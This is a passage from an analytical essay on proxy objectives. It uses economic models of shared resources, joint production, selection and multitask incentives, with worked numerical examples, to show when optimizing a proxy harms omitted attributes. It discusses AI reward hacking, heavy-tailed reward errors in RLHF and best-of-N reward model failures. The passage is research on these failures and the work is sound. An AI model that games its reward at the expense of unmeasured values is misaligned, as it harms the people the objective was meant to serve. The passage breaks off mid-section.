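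Romer calls nonrivalry an idealization. A design has to be stored on paper or a disk, and copying it costs something, but his theory of growth doesn't depend on whether that cost is zero or just close to zero. The difference matters for Theorem 1, which applies to any use of shared resources, however small. If applying a safety rule takes a millisecond of processor time that could be used to increase the proxy, a complete maximizer would drop the rule to save the millisecond.

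Weights are also nonrival only once they exist. Econlib's chapter describes a fire station that protects two houses at the same time but protects the nearer one better, and the station can stand in only one place. Likewise, a police force that trains mainly to break up riots is less use against safecrackers. Developers face similar choices during training, because computation and staff time spent on one behaviour are unavailable for another. Two attributes may therefore compete while a model is in training and stop competing once it is in use.

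### Fungibility

Two attributes that each need a different scarce input may still not compete if the agent can't convert one input into the other. Inputs are *fungible* to the extent that the agent can convert one into another.

Suppose a drone photographs farmland. The proxy attribute is the area it covers, which its battery limits. The omitted attribute is the detail of the pictures, which the space on its memory card limits. Both inputs are scarce, but taking less detailed pictures saves only card space, which can't extend the flight. Reducing detail therefore doesn't help a controller maximize area, provided that more detailed pictures don't require slower flight.

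The farmer who bought the drone, by contrast, had £500 to spend on both the card and the battery. A larger card meant a smaller battery, so detail and area did compete. After the purchase, the farmer could no longer trade one for the other. Whether detail and area compete therefore depends on which decisions the agent controls. A controller that could also sell the card and order a better battery would face the farmer's trade-off. At the largest scale, an agent might be able to convert almost any matter or energy from one use to another.

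### Four hard cases

A true answer can take as few resources to produce as a false one. "The shop closes at six" and "The shop closes at nine" are equally long and take practically the same computation. Giving the wrong closing time frees no resources if the system already has the correct one, but if it has to look the time up, accuracy competes with speed.

However, a system may give a false answer even when a true one takes the same resources. If its proxy is the number of visits to the shop, it may give the later time because more customers will then set out. A graph of visits against truthfulness would look as if the two competed for a resource, even though the false answer saves none and increases visits through its effect on customers.

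Privacy is harder to classify, because people lose it when their information is copied. If a clinic's software sends a patient's record to an advertiser, the clinic and the patient both still have the record, but the patient can no longer exclude others from it. Frischmann notes that an originator who keeps an idea secret may have to take precautions and miss opportunities to use it, and the same is true of the record. The precautions use rival inputs, such as processor time for encryption and staff time for checking who is requesting the record.

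The missed opportunities involve a nonrival input. Keeping the record secret prevents uses that would raise the proxy, and ending the secrecy allows all of them at once. Software that maximizes advertising revenue could therefore gain by giving up privacy even if the precautions were free. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's cost function can represent this trade-off, since C describes only which combinations of attributes are feasible, not why. But the word "resources" is misleading here because no one can reliably take back a leaked record, while space on a crowded road becomes available again overnight.

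AI safety researchers often use the example of a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. The robot doesn't consume the vase or need its material. Suppose the room is 10 metres across, the vase stands halfway, and the robot has to pass one metre to the side to avoid it. If the robot takes two straight legs, it travels 2√(5² + 1²) metres, or about 10.2 metres. At half a metre per second, avoiding the vase adds about 0.4 seconds to the trip.

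A robot that minimizes only travel time will drive through a vase in its path if the collision delays it no more than a detour would. The vase's value doesn't enter the calculation. A penalty for breaking it equivalent to one second of travel would be enough to change the route. If the vase stood two metres to the side, the robot could avoid it without losing time and would break it only through careless navigation.

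An attribute can be nonrival among the people who enjoy it and still be rival with another use. One person's swim in a lake leaves the water clean for the next swimmer. But a factory that discharges waste into the lake uses up its capacity to process waste, and Frischmann observes that too much pollution may preclude swimming. It therefore makes little sense to classify the lake as rival or nonrival without naming the uses.

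This also changes the conclusion about the steelworks that kills fish, because the plant and the fish both use the river's capacity to absorb waste. Letting the fish die saves the cost of treating the waste, and the steelworks can spend that money on making more steel. If treatment were free and the steelworks dumped its waste anyway, the dead fish would be only a side effect.

Frischmann imagines a private owner who shuts swimmers out of a lake so that it can take more pollution. He argues that this choice doesn't prove the owner counted all the costs and benefits and picked the best use, since an owner may find it easier to profit from pollution than from the benefits that swimmers get. In effect, the owner is maximizing income, a proxy that omits part of what makes the lake valuable.

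### A test for competition

To find out whether an omitted attribute competes with a proxy attribute, ask what the agent could do with whatever is freed when the omitted attribute falls. In simple cases the answer is a number. Suppose that lowering the omitted attribute by one unit frees *a* units of an input. The agent can exchange each of these for *k* units of an input that the proxy attribute needs, and each of those adds *g* units of the proxy attribute. The marginal rate of transformation is then

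a × k × g,

and the two attributes compete for resources only if all three numbers are above zero.

Suppose a help-desk system's proxy is the number of questions it answers. An answer takes 10 seconds of processor time, and checking it against the manual takes another 2. Skipping one check frees 2 seconds (a = 2), the same processor can use them to answer questions (k = 1), and each second produces a tenth of an answer (g = 0.1). Each check therefore reduces output by 0.2 answers. If the checks run on a separate processor that can't do anything else, k is zero. If no customers are waiting, g is zero. If the system can give a correct answer without the check, dropping accuracy frees no time, so a is zero.

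The exchange rate k is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because people may not think of every use for a freed resource. For example, they may overlook that empty space on the drone's memory card can help it cover more ground by storing a detailed wind map, which lets the drone plan a more efficient flight.

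## Joint production of measured and unmeasured goods

Testing for competition starts with lowering the omitted attribute. When a single process makes both attributes, the agent may be unable to do this without also losing some of the proxy attribute. For example, a farmer who wants fewer hides has to raise fewer cattle, which also reduces the amount of beef.

### Fixed proportions, top-ups and by-products

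*Joint production* is any process in which making one attribute also makes another. The simplest cases have fixed proportions. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, gave the example of coal-gas and coke, which come from the same coal in the same operation. A gasworks operator who needed only the gas would have to spend as much and would still produce the coke.

Mill also counted mutton and wool as joint products, but only "in a more partial sense". A farmer who slaughters a given flock gets a fleece with every carcass, but over several generations breeders can change how much meat and wool each sheep yields. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), reported that imports of foreign wool led English breeders to select for heavy meat at an early age, even if this made the wool somewhat worse.

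Those breeders still earned something from wool, while a proxy that omits an attribute gives it no value. Marshall considered that case too, and thought wheat farmers would try harder to grow plants with more ear and less stalk if straw were worthless. He concluded that producers have a reason to change the amount of a joint product unless nobody will buy it and it costs nothing to remove. His straw example suggests a further condition for this exception, that the product must not use up anything the other one needs. A wheat plant's growth can go into the stalk or the ear, so the two compete even though they grow together.

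Many joint products share one input and also receive separate spending. A sheep farmer pays once for pasture, which produces both meat and wool, and again for shearing. Conservationists rely on a similar arrangement when they protect an *umbrella species*, whose habitat needs are broad enough to cover those of many other species. Chinese planners created nature reserves with the giant panda in mind, and *Sympatric Distribution of Giant Pandas and Red Pandas in Sichuan Province* examines whether such reserves also help the red panda. The forest is the shared input, but if red pandas need something that giant pandas don't, a reserve planned only for giant pandas may lack it.

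Joint products can also be harmful. Baumgärtner, in *Ambivalent joint production and the natural environment*, attributes many kinds of environmental damage to unwanted substances produced along with wanted goods. Whether people want an output depends on the context. Marshall noted that farmers in the American West used to burn their straw until manufacturers found uses for it. Baumgärtner, Dyckhoff and colleagues (2001), in *The concept of joint production and ecological economics*, derive joint production from thermodynamics. Matter that enters a process must also leave it, so whatever doesn't end up in the product becomes another output.

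Suppose a dye factory turns 100 kilograms of raw material into 80 kilograms of dye and 20 of sludge, which pollutes a river. A system that maximizes dye gains nothing from the sludge and would adopt a process that turned some of it into dye, but it has no reason to spend resources on treating the rest. The damage therefore grows with output and stops growing when output does, which may be well before the river is as polluted as it could be.

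Economists also apply "jointness" to products that compete. *Allocatable Fixed Factors and Jointness in Agricultural Production* lists land as one cause of jointness, because a farmer must divide a fixed amount of it between crops, but says this cause has very different implications from the others. Evidence that two outputs depend on each other therefore doesn't establish whether pursuing one will raise or lower the other.

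### Economies of scope

A producer has *economies of scope* if making two goods together costs less than making them separately. Beef and hides are a standard example. The textbook chapter *7.5 Cost of Producing Multiple Goods* points out that a producer who made them separately, throwing away the unused part each time, would need two steers instead of one, and more labour.

Panzar and Willig (1981), in *Economies of scope*, linked such savings to inputs shared by several production lines. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, list machines that can make several products, knowledge of one product that helps with a related one, a management team that oversees several lines, and advertising for a common brand. These inputs are at least partly nonrival within the firm.

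Nehring and Puppe, in *Modelling Cost Complementarities in Terms of Joint Production*, illustrate joint production with BMW cars. To build its first 525td, the company pays for firm-wide overheads, the development of the 5-series, the design of that model and the car itself. A second 525td adds only the cost of the car. A 528i adds the costs of designing that model and building the car, because the company has already paid for the overheads and the development of the 5-series.

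Another of their examples shows that a shared input gives an unmeasured good only limited protection. A seller drives from the edge of town to shops along a single road, and pays for the distance to the farthest shop plus a fixed cost of unloading at each one. Suppose unloading costs 2. Serving only the shop at distance 10 costs 12, serving only the shop at distance 3 costs 5, and serving both on one trip costs 14. These are clear economies of scope, since adding the nearer shop costs 2 instead of 5. But if the seller's proxy counts only deliveries to the farther shop, the van will pass the nearer one without stopping, because the stop would still add 2 to the cost.

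With economies of scope, adding an omitted attribute to the objective takes few extra resources, but these economies may do nothing for the attribute until it is added. A shared input protects an omitted attribute only if the input improves that attribute somewhat without extra resources devoted to it.

Studies of manufacturing firms have estimated the benefits of sharing inputs. Koh and Raval used surveys of more than 400 large American firms a year from 1974 to 1977, which separated the inputs of each business line from those shared across the firm. Two-thirds of the firms reported shared capital and shared management or marketing. In the fitted model, halving the shared inputs would reduce an average firm's revenue by 3.4 per cent, or by 4.0 per cent in firms with ten or more lines. Ding (2023), in *Industry Linkages from Joint Production*, estimated that a 10 per cent increase in one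 industry's output lowers prices in others by 0.4 per cent on average, and that the effect is concentrated in industries that use similar knowledge.

These effects are real but modest, and they come from firms that earn money on all their lines. An omitted attribute receives only the shared input. Koh and Raval dropped lines that reported no capital or management spending of their own, so their data can't show how well a line would do with the shared input alone.

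### A budget with a shared input

Suppose a school has a budget of R = 100. It can spend an amount g on reading lessons, which raise both test scores and curiosity, x1 on practice papers, which raise only scores, and x2 on projects, which raise only curiosity. Let

s1 = √g + √x1 (score) and s2 = √g + √x2 (curiosity), with g + x1 + x2 = 100.

The square roots mean that each further unit of spending adds less than the one before. If the proxy is s1 alone, the school spends nothing on projects. Lessons and practice papers raise scores by the same amount for the same spending, so the school splits the budget equally between them, with g = x1 = 50. The score is 2√50, or 14.14. Curiosity is √50, or 7.07, although the objective doesn't include it. If true utility is the sum of the two, it is 21.21.

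Maximizing the total requires a different split. An extra unit of spending on lessons now counts twice and adds 1/√g to the total, while an extra unit on practice papers adds 1/(2√x1). The total is highest when these are equal, which happens when g is four times x1, and the same holds for x2. The school should therefore spend 66.7 on lessons and 16.7 on each of the others, which gives 12.25 of each attribute and a total of 24.49.

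| Lessons (g) | Practice (x1) | Projects (x2) | Score (s1) | Curiosity (s2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 14.14 | 7.07 | 21.21 |
| 54.3 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 14.10 | 8.00 | 22.10 |
| 62.2 | 33.3 | 4.5 | 13.66 | 10.00 | 23.66 |
| 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 12.25 | 12.25 | 24.49 |

Without reading lessons, s1 would be √x1 and s2 would be √x2. Maximizing scores would then put the school at (10, 0), with curiosity at its minimum, as in Theorem 1. With the lessons, the frontier ends at (14.14, 7.07). Curiosity stays well above its minimum because the school can't reach the highest score without also producing curiosity.

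The assumption that cost strictly increases with curiosity (s2) fails when curiosity is no more than half the score (s1). In that range, the minimum cost of reaching at least (s1, s2) is s1²/2, which does not depend on s2. For example, a score of 14.14 uses the whole budget whether the school requires a curiosity of 0, 3 or 7. Lowering s2 therefore frees no resources, so the second step of Theorem 1's proof fails.

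Lowering curiosity can even be expensive. The cheapest way to reach a score of 12 costs 72 of the school's budget of 100 and yields a curiosity of 6. To keep the score at 12 while reducing curiosity to 2.26, the school would have to replace most of its lessons with practice papers and spend the full 100.

Once curiosity exceeds half the score, the two compete again. As long as neither attribute is more than twice the other, the cost is

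(2/3)(s1² − s1·s2 + s2²),

and extra curiosity requires extra money. The first extra units are almost free. Raising curiosity from 7.07 to 8 lowers the score by only 0.04. The formula also gives the economies of scope: 12.25 units of both attributes cost 100 together, while separate programmes would cost 75 each.

Curiosity is 5.18 lower under the proxy than in the best state. Most of that gap, 4.08, comes from the missing top-up. The other 1.09 comes from the reading lessons, because a system that counts only scores leaves out half of what the lessons do and provides too few of them.

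### Attributes that are worth more together

Attributes that help each other in production are easy to confuse with attributes that are more valuable together. Marshall called these *joint supply* and *joint demand*. Wheat and straw have a joint supply because they come from the same plant. Hops and malt have a joint demand because brewers need both for ale, but making malt doesn't produce hops. A system told to maximize a brewery's malt on a fixed budget would buy no hops, and the malt would be worth little without them.

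Joint supply limits how far the omitted attribute falls, while joint demand makes each fall more harmful. If the school's true utility is the product s1·s2, neither attribute is worth anything without the other. Without reading lessons, the best state is worth 50 and maximizing scores leads to zero. With them, the best state is worth 150 and maximizing scores leads to 100, so joint production reduces the loss from total to one third.

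### Proxies that include every attribute

Some proxies include every attribute but give them the wrong weights. In work from Dovetail Research, Cross and colleagues call these *tradeoff proxies*. A tradeoff proxy is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute that people value, as true utility does, but it may trade one attribute for another at different rates than true utility. In the school with ten hours to divide, suppose people value 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y. The best state is (10, 0), worth 20, but maximizing the proxy leads to (0, 10), worth 10.

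Their theorem shows how bad this can get when the feasible set is bounded. A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if, as optimization becomes ever more powerful, the expected value to humans ends up at η or lower, regardless of the optimization method and starting probabilities. An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to humans, so optimizing the worst tradeoff proxy drives human value down to its lowest level on the frontier.

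A proxy that rises with every attribute can't peak below the frontier, because the system could raise some attribute there without lowering another. Conversely, every state on the frontier is the peak of some tradeoff proxy. No other feasible state is at least as good in every attribute, so one can draw a downward-sloping curve, or a surface if there are more than two attributes, that touches the feasible set only at that state. A function that has this curve as one of its contours, and rises as the curve shifts outward, is a tradeoff proxy that peaks at that state.

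In their restaurant example, the frontier ends at a point with the most meals and no customer satisfaction, so by the theorem some proxy that gives credit for both attributes is maximized there. Suppose the agent can also buy a better oven, which cooks faster and improves the food. An agent with almost no incentive to please customers would still buy the oven to serve more meals. The frontier would then end at a point with some customer satisfaction, and maximizing even the worst proxy that gives credit for both attributes would leave customers with some satisfaction.

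Joint production reduces the danger in this way whenever it cuts off the bad ends of the frontier. With reading lessons, the school's frontier runs from (14.14, 7.07) to (7.07, 14.14), and its worst total is 13 per cent below the best. Without them, the frontier runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and its worst total is 29 per cent below the best. If a proxy gave scores ten times the weight of curiosity, curiosity would be 8.05 with the lessons and 1.00 without them.

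When two goods are produced in fixed proportions, the frontier is a single point. A farmer with ten cattle can have at most ten carcasses and ten hides, so every tradeoff proxy leads to (10, 10). Cross and colleagues call a feasible set "sturdy" if no tradeoff proxy on it is even partly catastrophic, and they consider such sets unnatural. A herd is nearly sturdy on any given day, but breeders can bring the trade-off back. Harmful by-products can create a long frontier even without a shared budget. For example, making more dye pollutes the river more, and the theorem applies to that trade-off too.

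The theorem does not directly cover omission, because a proxy that omits an attribute doesn't increase when that attribute does, so it can reach its maximum below the frontier. With the two separate budgets of 5, every tradeoff proxy leads to (5, 5), the only frontier point, but a system that maximizes s1 alone may stop at (5, 0). A farmer who counts only beef will produce ten hides but may let them rot. In the school example, however, omission leads to a frontier state, because no other split of the budget yields a score of 14.14.

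The theorem also proves only that such a proxy exists, and Cross and colleagues do not estimate how often training would produce one. They considered assuming that simpler proxies are more likely, but the estimate could then be arbitrarily high or low, depending on which abstract computer is used to define simplicity. A complete catastrophe, in which human value falls to its lowest feasible level, requires a feasible set with an odd shape, such as a tilted rhombus. If the agent can waste some of an attribute at the worst frontier state, an even worse state is feasible, so a tradeoff proxy can't reach the lowest level.

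### When a softer distortion is good enough

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that an optimized AI system will put too little effort into qualities that nobody evaluates. They accept that reasoning harder, for example, can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an unevaluated quality may "free-ride" on effort aimed at an evaluated one. But they hold that free-riding "attenuates but does not eliminate" the distortion unless the two qualities go together perfectly. They don't prove this, since their formal model gives every quality its own input.

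The school example supports them. Curiosity ends at 7.07 when it should be 12.25, and projects get no money. But this conclusion is much weaker than Theorem 1's, because less than the optimum may still be enough, depending on how much people need. If pupils do well as long as curiosity is at least 6, maximizing scores is safe. If they need 9, the school has to add projects to the objective or set a minimum. Because of joint production, such a minimum would reduce the score only slightly, from 14.14 to 13.95 for a curiosity of 9.

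The softer distortion, even where it is acceptable, lasts only until the agent has a better way to raise the proxy. Suppose a publisher offers drills that raise scores in the same way as reading lessons, except that each unit of money spent on drills does as much as 1.01 units spent on lessons. The drills do nothing for curiosity. A complete maximizer would replace all the lessons with drills, which would raise the score from 14.14 to 14.18 and reduce curiosity from 7.07 to zero. An agent that searches widely is more likely to find such a substitute, so an omitted attribute's success under weak optimization is a poor guide to how it will do under strong optimization.

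The source that both products share can also run out. Marshall recounts that when English ironmakers still used charcoal, tanners petitioned the government to keep out foreign iron. They needed oak bark for leather, and reasoned that the ironmakers' demand for charcoal would keep English oaks in production. But that demand also destroyed many of England's forests, and where nobody replanted the oaks, there was no more bark to harvest.

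## When attributes diverge without competing

Even without a shared resource like the tanners' and ironmakers' oaks, choosing by a proxy can give a disappointing result, because the option that scores highest on the proxy may be ordinary or poor in other respects. The omitted attribute doesn't have to fall to its minimum, though in some cases it still can.

### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose a charity wants to fund one of 1,000 schools and picks the one with the highest test scores, ignoring how curious the pupils are. No school moves time from projects to practice papers as a result, because the charity only selects among schools as they already are.

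If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the expected score of the best of n schools:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 1,000 schools, the result is 3.24 standard deviations above the average, where a standard deviation measures how widely the schools typically spread. It grows slowly, reaching only 4.87 for a million schools.

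Suppose also that scores and curiosity have correlation ρ and are *jointly normal*, so that a scatter plot of the schools forms an elliptical cloud. If a school's score is z standard deviations above average, its expected curiosity is then ρz standard deviations above average.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected curiosity of the chosen school |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 above average |
| 0 | Average |
| −0.5 | 1.62 below average |
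| −1 | 3.24 below average |

With a correlation of 0.5, the charity gets half the curiosity it would get by selecting for curiosity directly. *Why the tails come apart*, a forum essay, explains the gap with a picture of an ellipse. An ellipse has no sharp tip, so its rightmost and highest points are in different places. In the essay's baseball example, the balls that leave the pitcher's hand fastest are not the ones that cross the plate fastest.

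If the two attributes are unrelated, the chosen school is, on average, as curious as one drawn at random. Under Theorem 1, its curiosity would be at the minimum. It comes close to that minimum only if the correlation is −1, because the school with the highest scores is then also the least curious of the thousand.

When the list is finite, selecting for one attribute can mean accepting less of another, even if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose ρ is zero and the charity considers only schools with above-average curiosity. About 500 remain, and the best of them has an expected score of 3.04 instead of 3.24, with an expected curiosity of 0.80. The charity gives up a little score for much more curiosity because few schools are outstanding in both. If it searched 2,000 schools with the same filter, it could still expect a score of 3.24. A longer list doesn't change the tradeoff within a single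 school that has only ten hours to divide.

### Is negative correlation a kind of competition?

When ρ is negative, stronger selection lowers the omitted attribute, as competition would, but the cause may be different. Suppose an agent picks the house nearest a railway station for a buyer who also wants quiet. Nearness and quiet correlate negatively because trains are loud. But making the house noisier wouldn't bring it closer to the station, so giving up quiet frees no resources for nearness. The buyer can also make the house quieter by fitting thicker windows, without moving it farther from the station.

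Attributes can also compete despite a positive correlation, as they did in the schools with ten and sixteen hours. Biologists describe this with van Noordwijk and de Jong's Y-model, a simple model in which each animal acquires some resource and divides it between two traits. According to *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites*, the model predicts a negative correlation across animals only if the division varies more than the amount acquired.

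The same arithmetic works for schools. Suppose they have ten hours on average, split equally between practice and projects, and each hour adds one unit of score or curiosity. Half of a school's total hours varies with a standard deviation of 0.87, and the number of hours it shifts from one activity to the other varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both attributes then have a standard deviation of about 1, and their correlation is

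(0.87² − 0.5²) / (0.87² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.5.

Of 1,000 schools, the one with the highest scores has an expected score of 8.24 and an expected curiosity of 6.62. Both are well above the average of 5 because selection found a school with more hours, so the charity would see no sign of a conflict. But if the charity then told this school to maximize scores, the school would move all of its 14.86 hours to practice and curiosity would fall to zero.

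There is some evidence of this masking in animals. *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages* describes burying beetles, which raise their young on a carcass. Females with more offspring tended to have smaller ones, but only when they bred on small carcasses. Large carcasses may have held enough food for both number and size, which would be slack in the sense used here. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites one meta-analysis that found little or no evidence of expected trade-offs in many studies, and another that found a positive genetic correlation between survival and other traits. One possible explanation is that some animals acquire more resources than others.

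Livestock breeding involves both selection and competition for resources. van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, report that breeders who concentrated on growth neglected fertility, health and welfare, which often suffered. Competition for energy may be part of the reason. According to *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, the same gain in productivity can come from animals that take in more energy or from animals that spend less of it on maintenance and activity. Only the second takes energy from other functions. Inbreeding also contributed to genetic defects, which competition for energy doesn't explain.

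A correlation can also disappear once a system starts acting on it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines a proxy by its correlation with the true objective under a particular base policy, or way of behaving. In its traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes, but a system that pursued the proxy did worse on the true objective than typical human drivers.

### Independent errors with heavy tails

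*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) develops the earlier forum model, in which a proxy U is the sum of true utility V and an independent error X. The agent keeps only options whose proxy value is at least t, then raises t. Since V is part of U, one would expect this to raise V.

Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high true value V if the error X is normal. Suppose V and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an option has a proxy value V + X of 10. It could have an average V and an error of 10, or it could have 5 of each. Two values of at least 5 are about ten billion times as likely as a single error of at least 10, so the option is almost certainly very good.

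Now suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, so the chance of an error above 10 is 1 in 1,000. An option could also reach a proxy value of 10 with V at 4 and an error of 6, but the chance that both are at least that large is about 1 in 7 million. An option with a proxy value of 10 therefore most likely has an ordinary V and a huge error. As t rises, this imbalance grows and V returns to its average.

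The theorem has three conditions besides independence. V must have a finite mean. The error must be *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two independent errors add up to something enormous, one of them alone is usually responsible. And extreme values of V must be much rarer than extreme errors:

t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

As t grows, the expected value of V given U ≥ t then approaches its unconditional expected value. If instead the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and V has no upper limit, strong enough selection makes the expected value of V arbitrarily large.

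When the error is independent of V, selecting for high U does no worse on average than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the forum series behind the paper, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, requiring U ≥ t means requiring V ≥ t − x, which removes only the lowest values of V and can't reduce its average. Since this holds for every x, it also holds overall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the heaviest-tailed regime as actively harmful because expected value falls as optimization continues. With independent errors, it falls from a temporary peak back to the average. That average may still be bad, as it would be for someone who picked an untested medicine at random.

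The fall may also come too late to notice. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated choosing the best of up to 512 options. With the heaviest-tailed errors, the results peaked and then declined, but with one mildly heavy-tailed error they were still improving at 512.

Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a language model to earn a reward estimated from people's ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If rewards are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. A model that gives an answer with a reward of 10,000 once in every 1,000 replies, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10. Very high rewards are not especially rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, so making them slightly more common incurs little penalty. True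 utility can stay close to its original level. This part of the argument doesn't require independence.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether actual rewards have such tails. They scored 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. When they searched for unusually high-scoring texts, they found only modest rewards, on texts that the original model would almost never produce. They concluded that the reward models they tested were probably light-tailed, though future ones might not be. They also thought the independence assumption was probably false in practice.

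### Errors that depend on true value

When the error in a measure is not independent of quality, choosing the top scorer can give a worse result than choosing at random. Suppose a patient picks the clinic whose patients improved most on average last year. Small clinics average over fewer patients, so luck affects their results more. If small clinics also give the worst care, the top of a long list may consist mainly of bad clinics that were lucky. This can happen without any clinic taking anything from another or giving up good care to get a better figure.

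*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an extreme example. The true goal has an average value of 1 and can't fall below zero, and errors tend to be larger when the goal's value is smaller. An option with an error of 100 has an expected goal value of 0.02. Selecting ever higher values of the proxy drives the goal towards its minimum, the same end point as in Theorem 1, even though the example has no budget. So a very low value for an omitted attribute doesn't prove that it competes with the proxy attributes for resources.

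The errors don't need heavy tails either. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a system that generates n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose the rewards of correct and incorrect answers are both normal. Correct answers have the higher average, but incorrect ones have the wider spread. The highest incorrect reward catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

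n = exp(D² / 2S²),

where D is the difference between the averages and S is the difference between the standard deviations. If D is 1 and S is 0.3, this happens at about 260 answers. If S is 0.2, it takes about 270,000. Beyond that point the system becomes less and less likely to return a correct answer, even if the pool contains thousands of them.

Gui and colleagues looked for this problem in 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing short programs, the top eighth of answers by reward were correct less often than average. For three of the reward models, the program with the highest reward out of 32 was correct less often than one picked at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points. Such failures were uncommon, but tests with 32 answers per prompt can't rule out a decline that begins with more answers.

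### Side effects from indifference

An agent can also damage an omitted attribute incidentally, without gaining anything. Amodei, Olah and colleagues made this a standard topic in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed negative side effects as one of five practical research problems. They observed that an objective about one part of the environment may implicitly give no weight to the rest. The vase in the robot's path is a borderline case, because going around it took an extra 0.4 seconds.

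Suppose a robot carries pots between two sheds along either of two 20-metre paths, one of which crosses a bed of seedlings. The objective counts only the pots delivered, so neither path offers any gain over the other and the robot picks one at random. Each trip across the bed kills 2 per cent of the surviving seedlings. Half the trips cross it, so the expected loss per trip is 1 per cent. Of 100 seedlings, about 90 survive 10 trips, 37 survive 100, and fewer than one survives 500.

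As with the dye factory's sludge, the damage stops when the work stops. Unlike under a shared budget, the robot has no reason to seek out the remaining seedlings, but enough random damage can still destroy nearly all of them if they don't grow back.

People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so an indifferent agent is unlikely to improve things by accident as often as it harms them, though in principle it could. A random change to a planted garden bed, for example, rarely makes it better. Neth makes a similar point with Chesterton's fence, the story of a reformer who wants to remove a fence without knowing why somebody built it. Things are the way they are for some reason, so people who can't measure everything that matters should avoid radical changes.

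The robot may also have no record of the seedlings. An *efficient* system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense would always take the harmless path, because it never disturbs an attribute unless doing so increases the proxy. But the robot has to know which path is harmless. If it does, even a tiny penalty for crossing the bed is enough to make it take that path, and it delivers just as many pots.

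### Where the omitted attribute finishes

| Relation | Where the omitted attribute finishes | Effect of stronger optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | At its minimum (curiosity of 0, when the best state has 5) | Pushes it down until it gets there |
| Joint production, as with the reading lessons | Below its best level but above its minimum (7.07, when the best state has 12.25) | May find a substitute that removes the protection |
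| Selection, attributes unconnected | At its average | None |
| Selection, independent heavy-tailed error | True utility returns to its average | May raise it first, then loses the gain |
| Selection, errors widest where true value is low | Below average, possibly near its minimum | Can keep lowering it |
| Side effects from indifference | Anywhere from untouched to destroyed (90, 37 or fewer than 1 of 100 seedlings) | None, unless the agent does more work |

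A small change can move a case from one row to another. If the path across the seedlings were one metre shorter, the robot would take it on every trip, and about 13 seedlings would survive 100 trips instead of 37. A tiny penalty would no longer protect them, because the penalty would have to outweigh the metre saved.

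## Effort divided between measured and unmeasured work

A worker can neglect one task for another even when there is enough time and money for both. A teacher who has spent the afternoon marking practice papers may be too tired to plan a good science project that evening, even if she has nothing else to do. Economists describe this competition through the cost of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and one of their main examples was a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

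### One bonus, two tasks

An employer hires a teacher, who puts effort t1 into basic skills and effort t2 into higher-order thinking. A test measures only the first. C(t1, t2) is the burden of this effort on the teacher, in tiredness, boredom and lost leisure. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use C differently, to determine which states are feasible.) The teacher earns a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each point of test score, and the score equals t1 plus random noise.

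Subscripts stand for rates of change. C1 and C2 are the costs of a little more effort on each task. C12 is how much C2 rises when t1 goes up by one unit, and C22 is how much C2 rises when t2 itself goes up by one unit. The teacher adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it:

C1 = α and C2 = 0.

Under the second condition, the teacher may still teach higher-order thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some of this work without a bonus, up to the point where more would become a burden.

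Now suppose a larger bonus raises t1 by a small amount dt1. This changes C2 by C12 × dt1. To bring C2 back to zero, the teacher has to change t2 by an amount dt2 such that C12 × dt1 + C22 × dt2 = 0. Therefore

dt2/dt1 = −C12 / C22.

Each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the one before, so C22 is positive and the direction of the change depends only on the sign of C12. If C12 is positive, the tasks are *substitutes in cost* because more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, and the bonus reduces unpaid work. If C12 is negative, the tasks are *complements in cost*, and the bonus increases unpaid work. For example, a teacher who has just prepared a thorough lesson on fractions may find it easier to invent a puzzle about them.

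An employer who knows all this can adjust the bonus. Let B1 and B2 be the value to the employer of one more unit of each kind of effort. The bonus also exposes the teacher to luck, which has a cost of ½rσ²α², where r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the score. The employer raises α until the value of the extra effort, minus its cost to the teacher, no longer exceeds the added cost of risk. The best rate is

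α = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22)).

The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured effort, minus the value of any unmeasured effort it displaces. The table compares the best bonus with no bonus when B1, B2, C11, C22 and rσ² all equal 1.

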